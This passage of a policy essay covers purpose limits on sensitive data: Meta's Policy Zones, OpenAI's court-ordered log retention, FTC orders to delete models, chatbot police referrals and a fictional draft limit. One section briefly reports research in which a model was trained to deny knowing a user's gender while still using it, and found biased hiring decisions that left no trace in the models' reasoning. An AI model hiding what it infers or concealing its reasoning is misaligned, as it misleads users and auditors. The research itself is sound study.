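In an internal document that leaked in April 2022, Facebook's engineers described the problem that tags address. "We've built systems with open borders," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests*. They could not confidently promise that "we will not use X data for Y purpose". Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022), in *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data*, reported that they compared user data to ink poured into a lake, which nobody can put back in the bottle. The engineers added that regulators expected the company to make such promises, which increased its "risk of mistakes and misrepresentation", as quoted in InsideHook's *Facebook Apparently Doesn't Know What It's Doing With Your Personal Data*.

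Less than three years earlier, Facebook had accepted an order of this form, which banned it from using security phone numbers for advertising. According to Tangermann, in *Facebook Admits It Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Private Data*, the company responded to the leak by saying that the document did not show it was breaking any rules. That is fair, because a company can obey a rule without being able to prove it, but if the engineers were right, Facebook couldn't be sure it was obeying.

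Meta (2024), Facebook's parent company, describes Policy Zones, a system it built in response that attaches a restriction to the data itself so that it follows every copy. The system replaced an approach that relied on checks at particular points in the code and on separate datasets with lists of permitted readers. Under that approach, someone who read the data legitimately could still write it somewhere that had no check, and engineers had to audit the code again whenever it changed.

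Meta illustrates the method with "banana data", which may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. For distress flags, it would work like this:

1. Engineers find every place where the flags enter the system and attach a label, such as DISTRESS_FLAG. Automatic classifiers help them search.
2. A privacy team writes down the allowed purposes, such as offering helplines and withholding advertisements, in a central configuration separate from the data.
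3. The system traces where the flags already go. It reports violations at this stage but doesn't block them.
4. Engineers deal with each violation. They can label the destination too, cut off the flow, or "reclassify" it, which means recording that no restricted data really passes through.
5. They turn on enforcement. From then on, the system blocks any job that would copy the flags to an unlabelled place or use them for a purpose that is not on the list.

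Suppose an analyst wants to check that the block on advertisements works, and writes a query combining distress flags with records of who clicked on loan advertisements. Before the query runs, software works out which tables the query reads and writes, and the query fails unless the output table has the required label. If the query is allowed to run, a second service confirms that decision when the query opens the data. The new table carries the same restrictions, so a job that ranks advertisements can't read it. Meta (2025) states the general rule that restrictions on derived data must be at least as strict as those on its source.

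When a training job reads labelled data, the label passes to the job and to the model it produces. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes this for data from the company's AI glasses, where a training job starts only if all its data is permitted for the job's purpose. Within one company, a limit on data can therefore still apply to a model after the data is deleted.

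All this is expensive. Meta's system checks tens of millions of data flows a day, took years to integrate, and may need hundreds or thousands of engineers to implement a single complex requirement. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) describes maps of Meta's data flows with billions of links. A smaller company probably needs nothing so elaborate. Meta concedes that physically separating the data works at small scale, and a start-up could keep its distress flags in a database that the advertising team cannot access.

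### What tags cannot stop

The allowed purposes sit in one central configuration, so the system's owner could add "choosing advertisements" without changing the data. The labels would help with the new use, since engineers would already have located every copy of the flags. Meta restricts who may create, attach or remove a label, which guards against a rogue engineer but not against the company's executives. An outside auditor who could read the configuration's history might at least find out who changed the policy and when.

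Data can also escape its restrictions through reclassification, which the system needs. Without it, a table that had used the flags once, for some trivial reason, would stay restricted forever, along with everything built from it, a problem engineers call label creep. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) lists label creep among the main design challenges, along with managing reclassification and turning privacy rules into code. Somebody has to decide when data has stopped being sensitive, and that person can be wrong. They might reclassify a count of distress flags by city block because it looks harmless, though the Census Bureau's wartime tables of Japanese Americans were also only counts.

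Meta first tried to write such subtleties into the rules. Engineers found the rules so hard to understand that the company switched to plain labels and left the difficult cases to reclassification. This made the system usable, but more of the protection then depended on the people who review exceptions.

Meta's software follows database queries well but has trouble with some programs written in general-purpose languages, so for those the company has gone back to separating the data. People who set up AI training jobs can also manually override the label the system has inferred.

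The hardest gap to close is a fresh inference. Tags follow copies of a flag, but they don't attach when another system reaches the same conclusion independently. If an advertising model infers that someone is in distress from late-night activity and abandoned purchases, its estimate carries no DISTRESS_FLAG label because it wasn't copied from the flag. To prevent this, a drafter has to forbid the advertising system to estimate distress from any source.

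Nearly all the evidence about Policy Zones comes from Meta. Its posts give figures for how much the system checks, but not for how many forbidden uses it has blocked or missed. Marsala's talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (2025) covered Meta's early versions, including approaches that had not worked. That openness is encouraging, but an outside test would be far more convincing.

### Traits a model uses but never reports

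Purpose tags need a table or file to attach to, but a language model often stores its guesses about a user in neither. A chatbot might infer from a user's vocabulary that she left school early, and then simplify its answer. Like the estimates that probes found inside LLaMa2Chat, this guess leaves no record for engineers to delete, and the model can form it again from the conversation each time it replies.

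Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured how models' guesses about applicants' race and gender affect hiring decisions. When they asked commercial and open models to assess job applicants and added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. Instructions not to discriminate did not prevent this. The models could also infer an applicant's race or gender from hints such as the college they had attended. There was no sign of this in the models' written reasoning, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the bias.

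Changing the models internally worked much better than instructing them. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns associated with race and gender and neutralised them while the model was running. The difference in interview rates typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, and the models mostly kept their general performance. However, the method requires access to a model's internals and a list of traits chosen in advance. Race and gender are also easier to label in training examples than gullibility or despair.

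Stopping a trait from affecting an answer doesn't necessarily remove it from the model. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to remove gender associations from the lists of numbers that represent single words. Afterward, a simple classifier's accuracy at separating words associated with men from words associated with women fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance, but a small neural network still got 85% right. The experiment is old and did not involve a chatbot, but the same risk applies. Suppressing a trait may protect a user from biased answers but not from an insider who can train a better classifier.

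Suppressing distress everywhere would also stop a chatbot from responding to it helpfully. Ideally a company would suppress the trait when the model recommends a product but not when it sets its tone, though the two often happen in the same reply.

Other researchers try to expose the traits. Chen, Wu and colleagues' dashboard shows users the model's estimates. An auditor who simply asks the model what it has guessed may not get a true answer. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tailor its replies to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. One of the most effective ways to uncover the hidden knowledge was to write the first words of an answer and let the model finish the sentence.

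Exposing a trait means producing an estimate of it, which a limit may forbid. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by using conversations with invented users instead of customers.

### A deletion promise meets a court

A court can stop a company from deleting data, even though deletion seems safer than restricting the data's use. OpenAI promises to remove a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers joined the litigation. In January 2025 the plaintiffs complained that OpenAI was deleting logs they might need as evidence.

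Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. In her order of 13 May 2025, she noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would take such steps without a court order, and directed it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those due for deletion "at a user's request" or under privacy laws (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

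OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. District Judge Sidney Stein also left the order in place on 26 June. He treated users' choice to delete chats as a reason to keep them, since he thought it a "permissible inference" that some would do so because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

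OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect businesses with a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, because the company never stores their prompts or the model's answers. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were also exempt, but only because the court clarified that the order did not cover them.

OpenAI's promise had an exception for legal duties, so OpenAI did not break it. Still, someone who deleted a painful conversation in June 2025 could reasonably have expected it to be gone by August.

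The publishers and OpenAI later negotiated an end to the order. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) describe the terms, which the court approved on 9 October, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The general duty to preserve new logs ended as of 26 September 2025, though it continued for selected accounts linked to listed domains. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

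OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open it, solely to meet legal obligations. The data probably starts in April, a month before the order, because it includes chats that were still in their 30-day waiting period when the order came. The restriction on access is itself a purpose limit, but the public's only evidence for it is OpenAI's statement.

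The publishers were also demanding chats that users had not deleted. They asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary and deleted chats, so deletion protected some users from this demand.

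Only the publishers' lawyers may see the logs. Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but called them "only one factor in the proportionality analysis", Press Gazette reported. She also considered the burden on OpenAI minimal because it had almost finished removing the identifying details, so a step that protected users also made disclosure easier to order.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million anonymous conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes as recently discovered. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. The two orders together cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million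 the publishers first requested.

The publishers also wanted OpenAI to retrieve deleted chats, potentially millions of them, as Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. In July they asked the court to punish the company for deleting logs and for concealing that it had tools to search for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They want OpenAI to pay their legal fees for getting the evidence, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. A ruling for the publishers would give other AI companies a reason to keep logs longer once they expect a lawsuit.

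The publishers wanted evidence about news articles, but the order also covered intimate conversations because those were in the same logs. A company can reduce this risk by keeping distress flags out of its chat logs and discarding each flag when the conversation ends. It should also be able to suspend deletion for one region or product at a time, as Maatman and colleagues advise, so that it can offer a judge a narrower alternative to keeping everything.

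### Binding a trained model to a purpose

Deleting records does not change a model that has already learned from them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier extend their hospital example to hiring. A company that evaluates job interviews obtains the model, which can detect depression from a person's voice, and runs it on recordings of applicants. No patient's record has left the hospital, but the patients who volunteered have helped build a tool for rejecting applicants with the same illness.

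Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would limit both the model and its training dataset to the purposes for which the data was collected. Anyone who trains a model on the dataset would have to be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and keep to that purpose. Without this rule on datasets, the hiring company could train its own depression detector on the anonymised recordings. They would also make developers register with a supervisory authority if their models could be put to high-risk secondary uses.

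One answer to the complaint that purpose limits stifle open-ended research is to limit how the finished model may be used. Researchers can still look for unexpected patterns, and the limit guards against abuse of what they find. Patients might well be more willing to volunteer if they knew that no insurer or employer could ever run the model.

The 2024 paper's rule on datasets requires the model to follow the original purposes, while the version on the project's website requires only that the new purpose be "compatible" with them. The looser version would permit more useful research, but it would also reopen the arguments about compatibility that are already a problem under the GDPR.

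The GDPR still applies when an employer runs the detector on applicants, so the website's claim that no effective legal limits on reuse exist goes too far. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions from voices at work might also apply, although depression is an illness, not an emotion. The proposal would go further and stop the hospital from selling the model to the employer.

General-purpose models pose a more serious difficulty for the proposal. Chatbots are trained on web pages that people almost always wrote for other reasons, so a strict reading would forbid almost every large language model. But almost any model would comply if a company could declare its purpose to be "assisting users".

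An employer could also use a general model in place of the detector, by pasting an interview transcript into a chatbot and asking whether the applicant seems depressed. This wouldn't require any hospital data. The answer might be less accurate than the detector's, but the employer might act on it anyway. Restricting the use of the hospital's model would therefore honor the hospital's commitment to its patients but only partly protect job applicants.

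These objections make it unworkable to limit a general model to one purpose, but narrower limits are still possible. A distress classifier, a probe for social class and a version of a model retrained to assess applicants each do something specific, so a drafter can name a purpose for each and forbid other uses. For the general model underneath, it is more realistic to list forbidden uses, such as inferring an applicant's health. That ban would apply to an employer whichever model it used. It would be hard to enforce against someone running an open model on their own computers, since no provider would see the prompts.

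### Orders to delete algorithms

The FTC has made companies destroy models, which goes further than limiting what the models may be used for. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy algorithms derived from that data, but the company was already bankrupt.

The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum had more effect. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever, and the FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition and then used their photos to develop technology for business customers. The company had to delete the face-recognition models it had built with those photos, but it paid no fine. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and noted that the agency had previously let offenders keep such algorithms.

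Similar orders followed. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023, the FTC told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, to delete its images and any models developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to do the same, so an order can extend to models held outside the company.

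These orders remove a reward that a fine alone would leave in place. But they depend on a finding or an allegation that the company broke the law, so they don't apply when a company openly repurposes data it collected lawfully. They also arrive late. By then the company may have trained a successor on other data, and it can keep the customers the old model attracted.

Compliance is hard to check because a model's weights don't include a list of its training data. Labels like Meta's, which pass from data to model, would give an investigator a starting point. All these cases also involved fairly narrow systems. A regulator would hesitate much longer before ordering the deletion of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users because of one tainted dataset, and retraining it without that data would be very expensive.

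No such order covered Loris, so it is less clear what happened to the software it had built with Crisis Text Line's conversations. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022), Crisis Text Line asked Loris to delete the data. The request, as quoted in a forum discussion titled *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff*, does not mention models. A commenter there wrote that Loris would not delete the models it had already built, but gave no source.

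Loris said in 2021 that what it learned from the messages "sits at the core of the AI". After the story broke, it told Politico that its AI had since evolved, the BBC reported. Both statements could be true, because a company can keep improving a model for years without rebuilding it from scratch. By its account, Loris had stopped accessing the data two years before the request to delete it, so any model that depended on the data was already trained.

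Contentsquare, an analytics company, bought Loris in 2025. Loris advertises "proprietary AI models" proven on more than a billion customer interactions, and its product includes emotion detection, according to CMSWire's *Contentsquare to Acquire Loris AI for Conversation Analytics*. Nobody outside the companies appears to have established whether any of those models derive from the crisis conversations. If one does, Contentsquare now owns a model built from texters' messages, even if it never received the messages themselves. The charity could have prevented this uncertainty by requiring Loris, in the original contract, to delete the models along with the data and let an auditor check.

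## When safety flags are passed to the police

OpenAI sends some users' chats to the police without being asked, although it fought in court to keep chats from newspaper publishers. This is repurposing, because a flag that the company made to moderate ChatGPT becomes a report to the authorities. Many people support it, and few would want a company that read a plan for a murder to do nothing more than close the account.

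OpenAI needs no court order to pass a user's data to the police in an emergency. American law lets platforms disclose such data voluntarily but sets no specific safety standards for doing so, according to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网. The limit on disclosure therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own rules, which have changed several times since August 2025.

### From "may refer" to "we notify"

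In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI said that if a user seemed to be planning to harm others, a small team would review the conversations and "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI was "currently not referring self-harm cases", out of respect for users' privacy.

The word "currently" left room for change, and in September Altman announced an exception for suicidal teenagers in imminent danger whose parents OpenAI could not reach.

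By then OpenAI had already faced a hard case involving a threat to others, though the public did not know about it. In June 2025 its systems flagged the account of a young resident of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson. The company's leaders decided against telling the police and banned the account, but the user opened another.

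On 10 February 2026 the same person, by then 18, shot dead eight people, six of them children under 14, then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police only after the killer's name was public, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, by the law professor Geist (2026), quotes the company's explanation that the account had not met its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Canada's justice minister said the government would regulate if OpenAI did not make changes. In April, Altman apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

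Hindsight makes OpenAI's decision look easier than it was. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so reviewers could honestly have judged in June that nothing was imminent. It is unclear what the police would have done with a referral. A coroner's inquest will examine AI's role, how the killer got the weapons, and what mental health care was available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

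In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI wrote that it had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, means or timing. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June. The Logic reported that OpenAI also agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) put the looser rule into a public policy on 28 April. It uses "we notify" instead of the earlier "may refer", and "harm" instead of "serious physical harm". The risk must still be "imminent and credible", but reviewers can now decide that a risk meets that standard even when the user hasn't named a victim or date.

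For people in distress, the April policy describes crisis lines, alerts to the parents of teenagers and a planned feature that alerts a contact the user has chosen. It does not repeat OpenAI's 2025 statement that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police. The practice may not have changed, since 虎嗅网 still described self-harm as exempt in August 2026. But an adult who wants to rely on that exemption now has to find it in an older post, where OpenAI called it current practice.

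### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. It also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. In the same announcement, it gave its age estimate another use, which is to reduce the practical information about weapons that ChatGPT gives users under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

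Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or say how many concerned threats to a particular person or how many led to an arrest. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals.

The total also doesn't measure errors. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 200 referrals is at most one for every 4 million of them. Referrals are therefore rare, but the total would be the same whether the police found a real threat in 190 cases or in 10. Human review should make referrals far more accurate than raw flags, most of which were wrong in the earlier example. OpenAI would have to publish what the police found to show how much more accurate referrals are. It would also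 have to count the accounts that it reviewed but did not refer, and later linked to violence, as happened with Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI already publishes much more about the government demands it receives than about the referrals it makes. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, governments asked for the content of users' conversations or files 75 times in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of those cases, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter. Even if that rate had doubled by the summer, OpenAI's own referrals would have outnumbered the requests. If most referrals include the user's messages, as the two described below did, OpenAI now probably gives the police more conversations voluntarily than in response to legal demands.

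The half-yearly report could fill these gaps, but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or any other particular measure. It has promised to share "meaningful findings" and will decide which findings qualify.

### Two arrests

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals work. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and the state police then arrested him (Terra, *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho*, 2026).

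He spent 54 days in custody before being released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) attributes his release to a delay in the investigation, so the release does not show that the referral was mistaken. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

When OpenAI first described its policy in 2025, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked which country's police would be told about a user. In the Brazilian case, American authorities were told first. Three public bodies in two countries handled information about what the farmer had typed, and each has its own rules on how long to keep it and whom to tell. OpenAI's April policy sets no conditions on what the recipients may do with a referral.

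The farmer's lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter because a message about a killing means something different if the chatbot has just proposed a scene for a crime novel. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but an investigator would need the replies to rule it out. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that experts consulted by BBC News Brasil stressed the need to examine the whole conversation.

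A Florida officer described the same omission of ChatGPT's replies in another case, so it may be OpenAI's usual practice. OpenAI could be trying to disclose as little as possible. But the omission also excludes anything ChatGPT wrote that encouraged the user, which OpenAI has an obvious interest in not volunteering.

The Florida case is the best public argument for referrals. A 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026 and later described in detail how he would kill his former girlfriend and then himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers checked on the woman and found that she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today, he pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including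 aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. The woman's screenshots independently confirmed the threats, so the police did not have to trust a chatbot transcript. Using a referral as a reason to check on someone seems much safer than using it as the main evidence against them.

### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic also reports users to the police. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) describes a Florida woman who faced a second-degree felony charge in October 2026 after she told the company's assistant, Claude, about violent ideas and Anthropic contacted the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.

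In the other case, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Any company would call the police about that, but Anthropic had a direct stake in judging whether the threat was credible. A published standard would help to show that Anthropic treats threats against strangers the same way.

On this evidence, OpenAI is the more open of the two, since it has published a threshold, an outline of its review process and a rough count. A chatbot may truthfully tell a user that it cannot contact the police, even though the company's staff can read the conversation and do so. Brinsa's title points to this distinction, which users of either chatbot could easily miss.

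### Suicide attempts on a border officer's screen

A police record made to protect someone can reach another country's border officers, as a Canadian case shows. In November 2013 an American border officer at Toronto's airport turned away Ellen Richardson, a Toronto woman on her way to a cruise, because of a mental health episode in 2012. She had attempted suicide that year, and the Toronto police had responded to a 911 call for help.

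*Crossing the Line*, a report by Ontario's privacy commissioner (Cavoukian, 2014), traced how the information travelled. Toronto police entered every suicide attempt in a national police database run by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). An agreement with the RCMP let the FBI search that database, and the FBI had extended access to the department that runs border control. Richardson's call for help was therefore visible to a foreign official deciding whether to let her travel.

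Toronto's police said that RCMP rules, provincial policy and leading mental health experts all supported recording every attempt. Cavoukian checked each claim and found that none of them did. Other forces in Ontario decided case by case whether to record an attempt. The RCMP and the provincial police also argued that entering a record was not a disclosure until another agency looked it up. Cavoukian rejected this argument because the entry let other agencies see the information at any time.

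Her analysis depended on purpose. Police may record a suicide attempt so that they have an account of the incident, but sharing it widely serves public safety only if the person may endanger others or needs protection in custody. She proposed that police share a record only if at least one of four conditions applied:

- the person used or threatened serious violence against others
- the person seemed to be trying to provoke the police into killing them
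- the person had a history of serious violence or harm to others
- the attempt took place in police custody.

Toronto's police did not stop immediately, and the commissioner's office went to court in 2014. The office dropped the case after the police and the RCMP built a way to hide such entries from American users, according to CFJC Today's *Privacy watchdog drops case against Toronto police over attempted suicide info*. Toronto police also reviewed their existing records against the four conditions and other factors, such as the records' age, and removed 9,766 of 15,180, nearly two-thirds.

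The fix was incomplete. In *Disclosure of information about complainant's attempted suicide* (2017), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that sharing one traveller's record had been unlawful. The agreement with the FBI allowed use only for "criminal justice purposes", which covered law enforcement, but at the time the agreement did not define law enforcement, and the RCMP maintained that the term included screening travellers. The RCMP had also set the new control to share entries with the United States unless an officer chose otherwise, and it refused to reverse that default.

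There is no evidence that an OpenAI referral has reached a border officer. But in the Brazilian and Florida cases, OpenAI reported users to the FBI, which gave border officers access to Canada's records. Someone OpenAI reports by mistake could find out years later when applying for a visa. A company that refers users should at least tell the police when it learns that a report was wrong and ask them to correct or delete their copy.

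### Would people stop talking?

Cavoukian worried that people would start to weigh the benefits of calling the police about a suicide attempt against the risk of being refused entry to the United States, but she did not measure whether they did. One man in her report, a lawyer, became afraid to travel to the United States after border officers questioned him about an accidental overdose. His fear is a real harm, but it does not show that anyone avoided calling for help.

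The evidence about chatbots is no better. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger when they learned in 2025 that OpenAI might report them, but angry users may still tell the chatbot the same things. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Disclosure clearly had not collapsed, but without a figure from before the announcement, nobody can say whether it had fallen. Many of those users had also probably never heard of the policy.

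Even a small effect could matter, because so many people confide in ChatGPT. If news of referrals led 1% of those 1.2 million people to keep quiet, that would be 12,000 people a week, compared with about 15 referrals. For the policy to do more good than harm, the benefit of an average referral would have to be about 800 times the harm of an average lost disclosure. This is possible, since a referral might prevent a massacre, and many of the 12,000 would have received only a helpline number. The 1% is a guess, but OpenAI is best placed to measure the real figure. It could publish the share of users in several countries who disclose suicidal thoughts before and after its policy makes the news.

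Much of this harm could be avoided. OpenAI has said that it reports threats to others, so an adult who is a danger only to herself should have little to fear from the police, but she has to know and believe that. If OpenAI's practice has not changed, it could easily repeat in its current policy what it said about self-harm in 2025.

Wrongful reports are a separate risk. A reviewer sees text and an account, and may not know who was typing. Slashdot raised the possibility of someone impersonating an enemy and typing violent threats to send armed police to the enemy's door. Novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers showing off can also sound dangerous. The looser criteria make such mistakes more likely, because a reviewer no longer needs a named target or date, the details police could most easily check.

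These objections support careful referral with outside checks more than they support ending referrals. If OpenAI's staff read a credible plan to kill a particular person, that person's safety should outweigh the user's privacy. The case for reporting is much weaker when the conversation is vague and the only person at risk is the user.

### Amended or broken?

OpenAI's rule on threats to others is weaker than it was in 2025, but OpenAI changed it openly. It told a government, published the new criteria and promised regular reports. That meets much of Koops's test, which distinguishes innovation from function creep by whether anyone has acknowledged that the change needs discussion. The discussion came late, because OpenAI had already changed the criteria when it wrote to the minister. But OpenAI was partly responding to elected ministers, who had been demanding a change.

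For conversations that began after the announcement, this looks like a proper but unfinished amendment. No independent body has checked whether the 200 referrals met the published criteria. OpenAI agreed to involve Canadian privacy, mental health and policing experts in reviewing high-risk cases, but only those from Canada, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026). The April policy lets users appeal a ban but mentions no way to contest a referral. By contrast, Toronto's police eventually let people request the removal of a suicide record.

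The self-harm rule is harder to judge. OpenAI had disclosed the exception for teenagers, and its promise covered only what it was "currently" doing. There is no sign that it has reported a suicidal adult to the police, but nobody independent has checked, so the limit for adults is untested.

Canada's AI minister asked Altman to review suspicious past cases under the new criteria, and Engadget could not establish whether OpenAI had agreed. Such a review might find someone dangerous, but it would also break the earlier limit by subjecting people to a rule that did not exist when they decided what to type. OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by judging old conversations under the criteria in force at the time, which already allowed it to report an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

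## Writing and auditing a limit: a worked example

Suppose a fictional company called Pellow runs a chat service that detects acute distress so it can offer help. Pellow's circumstances are ordinary. It shows advertisements on its free plan, saves conversations until users delete them, and directs people in crisis to a helpline run by a charity.

Pellow publishes the limit below and also signs it as a contract with the charity, because an organisation can sue or withdraw far more easily than a user in distress can. The charity should not depend on Pellow for money, or it may hesitate to sue or withdraw.

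1. Inference. Pellow may estimate, from the current conversation alone, whether a user is in acute distress, meaning at risk of serious harm within days. No other Pellow system may score or label users for distress, whatever data it uses.
2. Permitted uses. Pellow may use the resulting flag only to soften its replies, offer the helpline, withhold advertisements and sales offers, and alert a safety reviewer.
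3. Forbidden uses. Every other use is forbidden. In particular, Pellow may not use the flag to choose, price or time an offer, to train another model, to judge anyone for credit, insurance or work, or to compile totals for neighbourhoods or social groups.
4. Access. The advertising system receives only a yes or no on whether it may show an advertisement. Named safety reviewers may open a flag after an alert. A log that Pellow's staff cannot edit records each opening.
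5. Duration. Pellow deletes the flag when the conversation ends, or after 24 hours if that is sooner. If a reviewer opens an emergency case, Pellow keeps the flag and the conversation for 30 days.
6. Emergencies and legal orders. Two reviewers who have read the whole conversation may together alert the emergency services if they believe someone is about to be killed or seriously injured. If only the user is at risk, they call a medical or crisis service where one exists, not the police. Otherwise Pellow discloses flags only under a legal order it cannot refuse. It publishes the number of disclosures every quarter.
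7. Amendment. Only Pellow's board may change this text, with the charity's written agreement and 90 days' public notice. A looser rule applies only to conversations that begin after it takes effect.
8. Sale. If Pellow sells its flags or its distress detector, the buyer must accept this limit.
9. Enforcement. An outside auditor publishes a report every year. A user harmed by a breach may claim at least $1,000.

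The list of forbidden uses isn't strictly necessary, since the permitted uses are a closed list, but it leaves an engineer or a judge less room for argument. The $1,000 comes from California's companion-chatbot law, which lets harmed users sue for at least that much per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). A later California bill, SB 1119, proposed annual independent audits of chatbot operators.

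The access log records whose flags reviewers opened, so it is itself a list of people in distress. Pellow should identify each conversation in the log by a random code and let only the auditor match codes to conversations.

The draft also makes the detector harder to check. Pellow is not allowed to keep flags to measure how often the detector is wrong, so it has to test the detector on invented conversations and will probably discover some errors late.

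### What a buyer takes over

The bankruptcy of 23andMe shows how a buyer could get round the sale clause. The company analysed DNA from customers' saliva samples and had about 13 million customers when it was sold in 2025. Laws in several states required a genetic-testing company to get each customer's separate, express consent before transferring their data to someone else.

Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale without that consent. According to the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 23andMe moved its business and data into a new company that it owned. It then sold that company for $305 million to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. Walsh ruled that moving the data within one corporate family did not count as a transfer to an outsider. The sale that followed changed who owned the new company,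 and the state laws did not regulate ownership.

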